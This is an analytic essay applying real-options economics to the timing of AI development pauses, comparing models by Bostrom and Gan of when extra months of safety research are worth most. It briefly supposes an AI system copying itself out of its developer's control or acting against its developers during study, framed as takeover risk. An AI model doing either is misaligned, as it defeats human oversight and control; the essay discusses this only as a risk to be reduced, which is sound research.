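The information discussed so far comes with time, even while the technology stays at its present level. Getting it is called learning by waiting, and one example is gaining better knowledge of how existing AI models fail. Other information comes only from building or deploying the technology further, which is called learning by doing. An oil company, for example, can't learn what lies under a particular field unless someone tests the ground.

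*Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) models a project with many stages. Each stage costs money and reveals a little more about the final benefit, which the sponsor receives only after the last stage. The sponsor can stop at any point. Uncertainty then becomes a reason to start, because the next stage may reveal that the project is excellent, and if it reveals the opposite, the sponsor loses only the cost of that stage. It can even be right to continue when the expected final benefit is negative before subtracting any costs. In the paper's main model, this happens when the standard deviation of the benefit is more than about 1.25 times the expected cost of finishing.

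In *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, Weitzman, Newey and Rabin applied the theory to the dispute over whether the US government should subsidise making liquid fuel from coal. They thought the government should ask only whether the fuel looked promising enough to investigate further, rather than whether to launch the crash programme then being debated, which aimed to produce one or two million barrels a day by 1990.

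Their two-stage example, given here with simpler numbers, shows why. A project has an expected reward of 90 and costs 10 for the first stage and 100 for the second, so committing to both stages at the outset loses 20 on average. Suppose the first stage will reveal whether the expected reward is 150 or 30, which are equally likely. The government pays 10 for the first stage and continues only if the figure is 150, in which case the second stage gains 150 − 100 = 50. The average gain is 25 − 10 = 15, so the project is worth starting, but only because the government can stop after the first stage.

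Under the paper's estimates for coal, the government should keep funding a $10 billion programme as long as it expects the fuel to cost at most $11 a barrel more than imported oil.

Irreversibility and uncertainty favour delay if information comes with time, and favour small early steps if it comes only from taking them. This is the defensible core of the case for releasing AI systems gradually. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies the same logic to how companies should adopt AI. It distinguishes between deploying, piloting and waiting, and finds that a pilot beats waiting only if the skills it builds are worth more than it costs.

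All these models assume that a small step can lose only what was spent on it. An oil company that drills a dry hole loses the money it spent on drilling. But a trial of a dangerous technology might cause the disaster it was meant to detect.

Return to the company with the risky technology, and suppose that waiting now reveals nothing. The company can run a one-period trial that reveals the truth. If the technology is dangerous, the trial itself causes the disaster with probability *q*. If the trial ends without a disaster and the result is bad, the company heeds it with probability *r* and otherwise builds anyway. The trial is worth

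72 − 80*q* − 72(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*).

The 72 is the value of learning the truth safely and acting on it. The next term is the expected damage from the trial, and the last is the damage from building next period despite a clear warning. If *q* is 0.1 and the company always heeds a bad result, the trial is worth 64, nearly as much as waiting for free information. If the company heeds only half of bad results, the value falls to 31.6. If it heeds none, the trial is worth −0.8, slightly less than building at once, because the company will build anyway and the trial only brings some of the damage forward.

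### Why a bad result might not stop anyone

In *What Is Not a Real Option*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) explain how sensible organisations end up ignoring warnings they have paid for. They object to calling every series of investments an option. The holder of a financial option watches a market price he can't influence, and the option expires on a fixed date. Adner and Levinthal call this "wait and see", and contrast it with the "act and see" of a company developing a new product, which learns from its own actions and can change its plans as it goes.

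In that world nobody can prove that a project has failed. A test can show that engineers missed a target with this design, budget and deadline, but not that they would miss it with another six months. Each missed target also suggests something else to try, and the managers running the project have more reason to believe in the next attempt than the executives who compare it with other projects. Without a deadline, they have to negotiate whether to stop. Adner and Levinthal conclude that a company holds an option only if it can say in advance what would make it stop and when. They accept that strict criteria will end some projects that had turned up something valuable by chance.

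McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, replied that this definition is much too narrow, because companies can also respond to bad news by shrinking, redesigning or delaying a project. Criteria fixed at the start reflect only what people knew then, even though the project was meant to teach them more. They regard setting criteria in advance as one useful practice among many.

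For ordinary products, McGrath and colleagues are probably right, since a project that runs too long wastes some money and may yet pay off. The case for continuing is weaker when the loss from continuing wrongly is four times the gain from continuing rightly. In the example, suppose a trial finds a danger and the engineers say they have fixed it. Building the repaired technology is worthwhile only if the probability that the repair worked is above 0.8, because at 0.8 the expected gain (0.8 × 100) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 400). Few people can honestly claim that much confidence in a quick repair to something they have just found they didn't understand. A company that allows itself to redesign and carry on therefore needs a strict standard for the redesign, and would do better to write it down before it has a product to defend.

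### Preparation as the alternative

*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay can beat acting now either because the later decision is better informed or because the action itself has improved in the meantime. Preparation improves the action. When engineers harden the design or a government trains inspectors, the technology becomes safer, even if nobody has learned whether it was dangerous before.

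Suppose one period of preparation makes a share *k* of the dangerous cases safe, so that the probability of a dangerous technology falls from 0.2 to 0.2(1 − *k*). The company then builds without any further information. Making a dangerous case safe raises its value from −400 to 100, a gain of 500, so preparation is worth 0.9 × 0.2 × *k* × 500 = 90*k*.

Whether preparation or a trial is better depends heavily on whether the company will listen. In the table, *q* is 0.1. The last column assumes a period of preparation removes a fifth of the danger and is therefore worth 18.

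| Chance that the company heeds a bad result | Value of the trial | Preparation is better if it removes more than | Periods of preparation that one trial period is worth, at *k* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 71% of the danger | 3.6 |
| 0.75 | 47.8 | 53% | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 31.6 | 35% | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 15.4 | 17% | 0.9 |

The last column is a simplified version of the comparison between reaction time and preparation time. A policy with a break-even ratio of 2 would be worthwhile if the company heeded every bad result, but not if it heeded only half of them. Whether hurrying is worthwhile can therefore depend entirely on how much one trusts the company to stop.

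A company that ignores warnings also gains less from waiting for information. Suppose that waiting alone would reveal a share of the dangers, and that the company would heed those warnings as often as it heeds warnings from a trial. If the company always listens, waiting beats the trial when it reveals more than about 89% of the dangers. If the company listens half the time, the threshold is about 88%. Poor listening therefore hardly affects the choice between waiting and a trial, but it makes both worse compared with preparation, which works without anybody having to change course.

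A company with enough time can both prepare and run the trial. Suppose it prepares for one period, which removes half the danger, and runs the trial in the next. The benefit of doing both outweighs the extra period of delay. If the company heeds half of bad results, the combination is worth about 55, against 45 for preparation alone and 31.6 for the trial alone. Even if it heeds all of them, the combination is worth about 69, against 64 for the trial alone.

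The weak point here is that nobody has a good estimate of *k*. It probably also changes with the stage of development, and models of AI timing are meant to capture that change. Preparing for a technology that doesn't exist yet may remove very little danger if people guess wrongly about what it will be like.

### When tests miss dangers

So far the trial has always revealed whether the technology is dangerous, but real tests miss some dangers. Suppose the company waits for a free signal that detects only half of dangerous technologies and never raises a false alarm. The company builds whenever the signal detects no danger, so it sometimes builds a dangerous technology, and the value of waiting falls from 72 to 36. False alarms also reduce the value of waiting. In this example, a signal that wrongly flags a tenth of safe technologies loses 7.2, the same as one that misses a tenth of dangerous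 ones.

A missed danger and an ignored warning have the same result, which is that the company builds something dangerous. We can therefore put them together. Among the dangers that don't cause a disaster during the trial, let *s* be the share that the company ends up avoiding. The value of the trial becomes

72(1 − *q*)*s* − 8*q*.

A test that detects every danger but leads the company to stop only half the time is worth as much as one that detects half of all dangers and always leads it to stop. Money spent on better tests is largely wasted if the company won't stop when they detect a danger.

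From this formula one can read off five conditions for learning to pay. One of them concerns *q*, and the other four determine *s*.

1. **The signal comes before the irreversible step.** This is Fisher's point about the developed land. A company that has already built can't use the news, however accurate it is. For AI the difficulty is to know which step is irreversible. It might be a public release, but it might also be the moment when a system inside the company gains enough access to copy itself elsewhere.

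2. **The signal bears on the next stage.** The trial necessarily uses today's version and the company wants to know about tomorrow's. Transfer is the share of safety knowledge gained on one generation of systems that still holds for later ones. If a danger appears only in larger systems, a flawless test of a small one will miss it. Roberts and Weitzman's main results also assume that a small amount of information changes beliefs only a little. They set aside projects with sudden breakthroughs or setbacks, which is what people who expect a fast takeoff have in mind.

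3. **Gaining the signal is survivable.** With a loss of 400 and a *q* of 0.1, the risk from the trial costs only 8. Make the disaster ten times as bad and the same trial costs 80, which gives it a value of −8 even for a company that always listens. It would be better not to build at all. Waiting for free information would still be worth 72, because waiting doesn't expose anyone to the disaster.

4. **Someone can and will stop.** This is *r*. The person who sees the result may lack the authority to act on it, and the person with the authority may have promised investors a launch date. A rival who would build the technology anyway can also make stopping look pointless.

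5. **The response outruns the danger.** In the example the company responds by not building, which takes no time. A real response may mean finding the cause, repairing systems that customers already use, or passing a law. If the danger spreads during those months, people can notice the problem, decide to act and still be too late.

The shares that make up *s* multiply, so several moderate weaknesses can greatly reduce it. Suppose that 80% of dangers show up before the irreversible step, that 80% of those findings hold for the next stage, that the company heeds 80% of the findings that hold, and that 80% of its responses come in time. The trial then avoids only 41% of the dangers. With *q* at 0.1, it is worth about 26 rather than 64, and preparation is better if it removes more than 29% of the danger. If each share is 90%, the trial is worth about 42.

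Because the shares are multiplied together, a company can increase *s* most by improving the weakest one. Raising that share from 40% to 80% doubles *s*, while raising a share that is already at 90% can increase *s* by at most a ninth.

### When expecting to learn argues for haste

The forest example suggests that it makes sense to be more careful now if you will know more later. Epstein (1980) proves this in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* for choices that are all or nothing and permanent. It also holds in his model of a planner who decides how much farmland to pave over for highways. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land he paves today.

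But the lesson fails in Epstein's model of saving. A person divides wealth between spending now and spending later, and expects to learn more about the return on investments before choosing how much to invest next period. The prospect of learning is a reason to save more, since a larger fund gives more scope to use the information. It is also a reason to spend more today, since better information improves how well off the person can expect to be later. The net effect depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how the person feels about risk. The prospect of learning raises saving if this measure is below 1, lowers it if the measure is above 1, and makes no difference at exactly 1. In a similar model of a company that orders machines now and hires workers later, the prospect of learning can make the order larger or smaller.

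This matters for policy because many climate advisers had taken the simple lesson for granted. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997), Ulph and Ulph showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions for deciding which way the effect goes. They then adapted an existing numerical model of warming and found that, for most parameter values, a society that expects to learn how harmful emissions are should cut them *less* today than one that expects to learn nothing.

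Money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, so both cutting and not cutting have irreversible effects, and a society that learns the worst can still cut harder later. The same reasoning applies to the risky technology if mistakes do less damage. Suppose the company could switch off a dangerous technology after building it, and so lose only 30 instead of 400. Building now would be worth 80 − 6 = 74, more than the 72 from waiting for perfect information. The break-even loss is 40. Below that, the ability to discover and correct the mistake is a reason to build sooner.

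Narain, Hanemann and Fisher defend the older view in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002). They show that some conditions other economists had treated as necessary for the cautious result are only sufficient, so caution can be right even when they fail. They regard the true exceptions they found as special cases that probably have little practical importance. Fisher had helped to invent the idea he was defending, but this doesn't weaken the mathematical argument.

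For AI, the disagreement is about how much of the damage people could correct after learning of it. A chatbot that gives bad advice is fairly easy to correct, because its developer can change it the next day. The damage from a system that escapes human control would be nearly impossible to undo, like the loss of the forest. Somebody who expects to learn a great deal from the next model may therefore have a good reason to hurry if the risk is bad advice, but a good reason not to if the risk is losing control.

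### Waiting to regulate

Option theory can also support arguments against the cautious side. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) uses it to argue that legislators should hold back on AI bills. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, is responding to the common complaint that technology is moving faster than the law. He argues that regulators hold an option of their own. They can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they understand what needs regulating, and a hasty rule uses up some of that flexibility. He adds that the United States already has plenty of law to rely on in the meantime. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, besides the powers to protect consumers and recall products. He considers detecting existential risks more important than preventing them.

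Some of this is right. A law written for the wrong danger can occupy an agency for years, and existing powers raise the chance that somebody can respond to a problem nobody foresaw. Rinehart also acknowledges a drawback of waiting, which is that companies experience a regulator's flexibility as uncertainty. Pindyck's earlier paper *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* makes that drawback look serious. It finds that governments that want to encourage investment may achieve more by being stable and credible than by cutting taxes.

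However, the argument wrongly equates two kinds of waiting. Waiting was worth 72 in the example because nobody built the technology in the meantime. When a legislature waits, companies carry on, so its wait is a trial in which the public takes part. The value then depends on *q*, the chance that the trial does the damage, and on *s*, which now includes the chance that a law takes effect in time. The OECD warns of the same problem in climate policy, where delay avoids wasted spending but lets irreversible warming continue. Laws are usually easier to undo than disasters, though industries and agencies grow around bad laws and defend them.

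Detection also can't replace prevention entirely, because detecting a danger helps only if somebody then prevents the harm. But if detection comes first, as Rinehart thinks, it needs its own preparation. Somebody has to run tests, developers have to report what they find, and an official needs the power to halt a project. Rules that provide these things commit a government to much less than a full licensing system would. They are like a seismic test before drilling, and the theory that gives a reason not to drill too soon also gives a good reason to pay for the test.

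## At what stage of AI development is an extra month worth most?

Waiting to deploy a dangerous AI system gives researchers time to make it safer, but some other disaster may strike in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises Damon Binder's 2021 result that the best time to deploy is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard. The background hazard is the yearly chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity first.

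Suppose superintelligence deployed today would have an 80% chance of being safe, and each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining danger. After one year the chance of success is 82%, a proportional improvement of 2.5%. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year, waiting is clearly worthwhile. But each later year removes a tenth of a smaller danger. After about 29 years the danger is down to about 1%, and another year of waiting adds only 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success, which is no more than the background hazard for that year.

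In symbols, let *R* be the chance that deployment ends in catastrophe, *r* the share of it that a year of research removes, and *b* the background hazard. A year of waiting raises the chance of success by a proportion *rR*/(1 − *R*) and loses a proportion *b*. So it pays to wait until *R* has fallen to about

*b* / (*b* + *r*).

If *b* is 1% a year instead of 0.1%, waiting should end after roughly 8 years, when the danger is about 9%. A government that fears it could lose a war next year has a high *b* of its own, so it may want to deploy while humanity as a whole would still gain by waiting.

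Assuming *r* never changes, this rule implies that an extra month is worth most at the start, when there is the most danger left to remove.

### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom asks Binder's question on behalf of people who are alive today. They lose far more by waiting, because many of them will die of age or disease before superintelligence arrives to prevent it. He assumes that people die at a rate of 1 in 40 a year before superintelligence and 1 in 1,400 a year after a successful launch, which is about the rate for healthy 20-year-olds now. Write *m*₀ and *m*₁ for these two rates, *p* for today's danger and *r* for the continuous rate of safety progress (0.105 if research removes a tenth of the danger each year). The launch date that gives people the longest expected lives is then

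*t* = (1/*r*) ln[ *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ],

or today, if the formula gives a negative number.

If the danger from advanced AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 8 months. Binder's rule gave 29 years for the same danger and rate of progress. Almost all of the difference comes from the harm assigned to a year's delay, which is a 0.1% chance that humanity ends under Binder's rule and a 2.5% chance that any given person dies in the 8-month calculation.

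The best wait is longest when safety progress is moderate. If the danger is 50% today, people should launch at once when research removes 1% of it a year, wait 9.4 years when it removes 10%, and wait 1.7 years when it removes 90%. Very slow progress makes waiting pointless for people who will die before it reduces the danger much, while very fast progress removes nearly all the danger soon, so a long wait is unnecessary.

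### A burst of progress once the system exists

In part of his paper, Bostrom lets the rate of safety progress change with the stage of development. He assumes moderate progress before AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he deliberately defines loosely). Once a system exists that a company could deploy as AGI, researchers can study it directly, and he expects a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall". He expects progress to slow again after the easy problems are solved.

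The table gives the rates he uses in half of his scenarios, and the last column follows from them. Each month's work removes a share of the remaining danger, so the proper comparison is between the logarithms of the shares left over.

| Stage | Length | Danger removed per year | Value of a month, compared with a month before AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 0 to 20 years | 5% | 1 |
| First months with the real system | 0.3 years | 70% | 23 |
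| The following year | 1 year | 25% | 5.6 |
| The next five years | 5 years | 5% | 1 |
| After that | No limit | 2% | 0.4 |

The paper assumes these rates rather than estimating them, so it doesn't show whether a month with the real system is worth 23 ordinary months. If the rates are right, the case for reaction time looks very strong, since few trades have a break-even ratio anywhere near 23. If researchers instead remove 10% of the danger each year before AGI, as in the paper's other scenarios, the break-even ratio falls to 11.

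Even at these rates, the high value applies only to the first 3.6 months of a pause. A developer that already intends to pause for that long can't get another 3.6 months at that value by arriving earlier. Its next extra month is worth 5.6 ordinary months, and once it has paused for about 16 months, a further month is worth no more than a month of preparation.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also works out how long the pause should be. These are the results for the rates above, assuming that life after a successful launch is twice as good, that people discount the future at 3% a year, and that they are somewhat averse to risk:

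| Years until AGI | Danger today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

More preparation shortens the best pause, because less danger remains when the system arrives. The best pause often ends when a stage does, so the same few lengths recur: 0.3 years (the end of the burst), 1.3 years (the end of the good year) and 6.3 years (the end of the five ordinary years). The sensible conclusion is therefore that a pause should last as long as research on the real system is going unusually well, not that a real pause should last 1.3 years.

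A pause also does more harm if nearly finished AI makes the world more dangerous, for example by helping terrorists build bioweapons. If the death rate doubles when the system arrives, the best pause falls from 1.3 years to 6.6 months, assuming AGI is available today and the danger is 20%.

### Should developers hurry to reach the burst?

If months with the real system are so productive, it might make sense to reach it sooner. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tests this by letting the decision maker shorten the stage before AGI as well as choose the length of the pause. Suppose AGI is ten years away by default and the danger today is 50%. The best plan for people now alive is to skip the ten years, pause for 1.3 years with the real system, and launch 8.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. The plan is the same if the danger is 20%. At 80%, it is best to launch about 7 years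 from now. The best launch date is as late as the default arrival of AGI only if the danger is 95% or more.

In this model, people should hurry even though hurrying makes the launch more dangerous. In the 50% case, ten years of preparation and a 1.3-year pause reduce the danger to about 16%, while skipping the preparation leaves it at about 26%. Hurrying is still better for people now alive because they would lose more from ten years of ordinary deaths than from the additional 10 points of risk, and because they want the better life sooner.

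Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives can use Binder's rule to judge the same trade. Hurrying raises the chance of survival only if the background risk of extinction, from everything except AI, is more than about 1.3% a year during the ten years saved. That is high, though perhaps not absurd to someone very worried about engineered pandemics.

Bostrom acknowledges that his calculation counts only the interests of existing people. When he posted the paper, he explained that he had planned a second analysis from the point of view of reducing existential risk but had set it aside. He also cites his own 2003 argument that very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk and we give weight to everyone who might live in the future.

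Giving weight to future generations is usually a reason to wait much longer, but how much longer depends heavily on how dangerous the world is in the meantime. In the 50% case, with his rates of progress and a background hazard of 0.1% a year, Binder's rule gives a best pause of about 53 years rather than 1.3. There is also no reason to shorten the stage before AGI, because progress then is 5% a year, compared with 2% a year at the end of a long pause. If the background hazard is 1% a year, however, the best pause is again 1.3 years.

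The first few months with the real system are the most productive, so someone who cares about future generations and someone who cares only about the living would both want those months more than any others. They disagree about how many of the less productive months are also worth having.

### When tests reveal how dangerous the system is

So far the decision maker has known the danger exactly, but Bostrom also considers a version in which nobody does. Before safety work reduces it, the danger is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work cuts the danger by another fifth, and a system fails with a probability equal to its danger. A very dangerous system therefore fails repeatedly, but a system with a 10% danger passes nine times out of ten and one with a 20% danger passes eight, so the tests barely distinguish the two.

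The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing its tests and wait if it keeps failing, rather than set a date in advance. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares this with the best plan when there are no tests. If AGI is five years away and research removes 5% of the danger a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average danger at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, where AGI is available at once, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the average danger at launch, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing can still be an improvement in that scenario, because those who launch early are mostly those whose systems have tested well.

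Testing adds the most, 3.6% of expected value, in a scenario where AGI arrives with no preparation. It adds only 0.06% after 20 years in which researchers removed 10% of the danger each year. Good preparation therefore partly replaces learning during the pause. Bostrom says these gains are small because he assumed the tests were infrequent and insensitive. He also assumed that decision makers act on the results.

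### State hazard and step hazard

In the models discussed so far, all the danger from AI comes at launch. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, spreads it over the whole of takeoff in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Takeoff here runs from the automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI. Gan models a company that divides its computing power among serving customers, making its AI more capable, and making it safer. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control.

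The danger has two sources, and the distinction between them goes back to *Superintelligence*. State hazard is the risk that accumulates each month a company operates a system of a given capability. Step hazard is the risk of each advance to a more capable system, however slowly the company makes it. If the company takes twice as long over the same advance, the step hazard stays the same but the state hazard doubles, because the company operates each dangerous system for twice as long.

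In this model, slowing down is therefore harmful in itself and helps only if people use the time to learn. Gan tests a rule that reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research. The rule delays the end of takeoff by a year and, if safety research achieves nothing, raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

Safety knowledge is a stock, *S*, which research adds to and which protects every later system. The chance of catastrophe per month is

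(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × *e*^(−*S*).

Each addition of 0.69 to *S* halves the danger from everything that follows. The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of the monthly rates over takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). In Gan's main scenario, if nobody slows down, *H* is 1.386, which gives a 75% probability of catastrophe.

### What one month is worth

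Suppose a company stops advancing for a month, continues its safety research, and then carries on exactly as before. Gan shows that this reduces cumulative hazard by about

*mA* − *w*.

Here *m* is the safety knowledge gained in a month and *A* is the cumulative hazard still ahead, so *mA* is the later hazard that the new knowledge removes. Waiting also carries a hazard, *w*, which is the state hazard of the system the company already has.

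At the start of takeoff, *m* is 0.0861, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is only 0.00235, so a month saves 0.117 of cumulative hazard. That lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. Gan's formulas give these values as an 18-month takeoff proceeds:

| Month of takeoff | Hazard still ahead | Removed by a month of learning | Added by standing still | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
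| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15.1 | 1.04 | 0.090 | 0.053 | 0.036 |
| 15.9 | 0.93 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of an extra month falls slowly for a year and then drops sharply. The last three months cover the upper half of AI's capability range and contain three quarters of the danger. After month 15.9, a company that stops holds a system so dangerous that another month of ordinary research can't make up for the danger. The rest of takeoff is still unsafe, but the company should have stopped earlier.

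The value of an extra month depends as much on how it is used as on when it comes. If the company moves the computing power it used for capability research to safety research, it learns 2.16 times as fast. A month at the start is then worth 0.255, and the value stays positive until month 16.7. If the company gives all its computing power to customers, it learns at half the usual speed, and stopping is no longer worthwhile after month 14.8. A month devoted to safety at month 12 is worth 0.21 by the same formulas, nearly twice as much as a month at the start with safety research at its usual rate.

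Gan's model starts at takeoff, so the paper doesn't put a value on preparation time, but its formula can be extended to earlier months. Before takeoff, all of the hazard is still ahead and standing still has almost no downside. If research on today's systems were as productive as research on the automated coder, and all of it still applied later, a month of preparation would be worth 0.119, slightly more than the first month of takeoff. If it were a third as productive and half of the findings stopped applying by the time takeoff began, a month of preparation would be worth 0.02, and the first month of takeoff would be worth about six times as much. In the model, the relative value of preparation and reaction time therefore depends on how productive the research is and how much of it transfers to later systems.

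### When should a year-long pause begin?

Transfer also matters during takeoff. A company might do better to wait for stronger systems before it pauses, because it would learn more from studying them, and less of what it learned would go out of date. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause in which the company shifts its computing power from capability research to safety. After the pause, the company follows the same path it would have taken without one, a year later.

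| Productivity of safety research at the end of takeoff | Early knowledge that still holds at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
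| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

In the first case, pausing at once lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. Higher productivity later doesn't by itself justify waiting, because what the company learns early protects more of the path. Losing half of the early knowledge isn't enough either, since delaying the pause to month 2.1 lowers the risk by only 0.03 points more. When both apply, the company should wait until month 9.2, which lowers the risk by 47.9 points instead of 44.8.

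Someone who isn't sure how far takeoff has gone should pause early, because pausing too late can lose much more than pausing too early. Even in the case that most favours waiting, a company that pauses at once gives up 3 points out of 48. Waiting too long can lose the entire benefit, because progress is fastest and the danger rises most steeply just as the time to stop runs out.

That advice is weaker if takeoff is slow. When Gan repeats the calculation with a 36-month takeoff, the best month to start the pause in the last case moves to 26.1, and pausing at once scores about 6 points lower than waiting until then. Losing half the early knowledge is then enough by itself to delay the best start to month 21.3, though that delay gains only about 1 point.

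### Repeating the same path with less computing power

A company that pauses for a year usually has much more computing power by the end. Gan points out that the company can use the extra computing power for safety, though proponents of the overhang argument see it as a danger.

In the scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. A company that would have used half of its computing power for capability research can wait a year and then advance at the same pace with an eighth of it, because an eighth of the quadrupled total equals half of the original. Every milestone arrives 12 months later, and customers and safety researchers can share the other seven eighths instead of the half they would have had at full speed.

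Gan's most cautious plan puts all computing power into safety research for 12 months and then follows the original path, with the remaining seven eighths still going to safety. This cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 2%, but customers get nothing for 30 months, which loses 13% of the value of five years of service. A less cautious plan spends 7.5 months on safety alone and then gives 39% of computing power to customers. It loses 4.1% of that value and leaves a risk of 8%.

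No real company would stop serving customers for two and a half years, and after a pause it would be under great pressure to use its larger computers to catch up. If it did so, again putting half of its computing power into capability research, a 12-month pause at the start would delay the end of takeoff by only 5.2 months.

Catching up isn't harmful in this model. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because the company moves faster through the later stages and spends less time operating each dangerous system. Such a pause raises the risk only if it begins after month 12.8. But the result assumes that a fast step is as dangerous as a slow one of the same size. That seems doubtful, since a company that advances faster has less time to test each system before building the next. Gan acknowledges that catching up could add risk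 if danger rises more than in proportion to speed, which is what people who worry about overhang have in mind.

### Limits on danger and delay

Gan wrote the paper mainly to find out whether a regulator can promise both that the danger in any month will not exceed a set level and that development will not fall too far behind a rival. The AI Futures Project has proposed a limit such as 1% existential risk per company per month. Gan uses a monthly limit of about 1.6% for each of three companies, or 0.0492 in total, and allows a delay of 12 months.

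Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit. Reducing it to the limit takes about 5.8 halvings, and each takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes into safety research, so the minimum is 17.2 months. An 18-month takeoff with a 12-month delay gives 30 months, so nobody can keep both promises under any rule if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. Gan shows that following the cautious plan is enough to keep both if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. Between 57% and 69%, it is not known whether both can be kept.

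A fixed limit on monthly danger can backfire if research turns out to be weak. Suppose research is a quarter as productive as the scenario assumes, and the company obeys the limit by slowing down and moving the freed computing power into safety. It then needs 52 months of delay instead of 12. When Gan rescales the hazards so that the risk at full speed is still 75%, the limit raises the total risk by 20 percentage points, because several years of moderate danger add up to more than a few months of severe danger. Setting fixed shares of computing power instead makes the dates predictable but leaves the remaining risk unknown.

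### Why the two papers give different advice

Bostrom advises moving quickly and pausing near the end, while in Gan's main scenario it is best to pause as soon as takeoff begins. They assume similar rates of learning. Gan assumes that a month of research at its usual share of computing removes 8.3% of the later danger, and Bostrom assumes a burst of safety progress that removes about 9.5% a month. But Bostrom's burst starts only after AGI exists and lasts 3.6 months, whereas Gan's researchers learn at their rate from the first day of takeoff and never run out of easy problems.

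The larger disagreement is about how dangerous a system is when it exists but hasn't been fully deployed. For Bostrom, the only loss from holding it for 3.6 months is the ordinary deaths of that period, less than 1% of the population. In Gan's scenario, the last system before the end of takeoff has a state hazard of about 0.60 a month, even after 18 months of the company's usual safety research. If the company paused there for 3.6 months and learned as fast as in Bostrom's burst, the chance of catastrophe during the pause alone would be about 84%.

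Whether Bostrom or Gan is right probably depends on how well a company can contain the system. Bostrom imagines researchers running it in a constrained environment, while Gan imagines an AI at work in the world. If a company could contain a nearly finished system and still learn from it, the state hazard would be low and a late pause would make sense. If the system can act against its developers while they study it, the pause has to come earlier, when the system is too weak to do much harm.

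The disagreement may also be partly about what AGI means. If Bostrom's AGI-capable system is roughly an automated coder, both papers favour a pause near the start of takeoff, but if it is close to superintelligence, they recommend opposite things. A policymaker who wants to follow "slow to berth" therefore has to know how capable AI should be before the slowdown begins.

Bostrom and Gan also have different aims. Bostrom weighs catastrophe against the deaths of people now alive, while Gan reports the risk and the loss to customers separately, without converting one into the other. This difference matters less for a short pause than for a long one, because a 12-month delay that cuts the risk by 60 points would easily pass Bostrom's test as well.

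### Which numbers are judgments?

Gan's results depend partly on judgments by the AI Futures Project, which supplied the 18-month takeoff, the 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed, and the roughly 40% risk if outside assessors judged each company's systems and the government capped the danger. Gan added other assumptions, such as an even split between state and step hazard.

The 8.3% a month is derived from these judgments, not from a measurement of how well safety research works. Gan treats the regime with outside assessors as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, and calculates how productive safety research must be for such a pause to lower the risk from 75% to 40%. If the regime lowered it only to 60%, the same equation would give about 3.6% a month. The first month of takeoff would then be worth 0.048 instead of 0.117, and the value would turn negative around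 month 14.4 instead of 15.9.

Many people think 75% is much too high. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. If the full-speed risk is 10% and research is equally productive, an extra month at the start lowers it to about 9.2%. Stopping still ceases to help at month 15.9, because the danger ahead and the danger of standing still shrink by the same factor. So disagreement about the overall level of risk changes how much an extra month is worth, but not which month is worth most.

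The length of takeoff should be the easiest of these inputs to check, since people can watch how fast AI moves from one milestone to the next. The published forecasts of this length that Gan cites have medians of 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The 75% and 40% estimates are much harder to check, because a catastrophe of this kind would happen at most once. The best available test is probably whether the people who make such estimates also predict smaller failures correctly.

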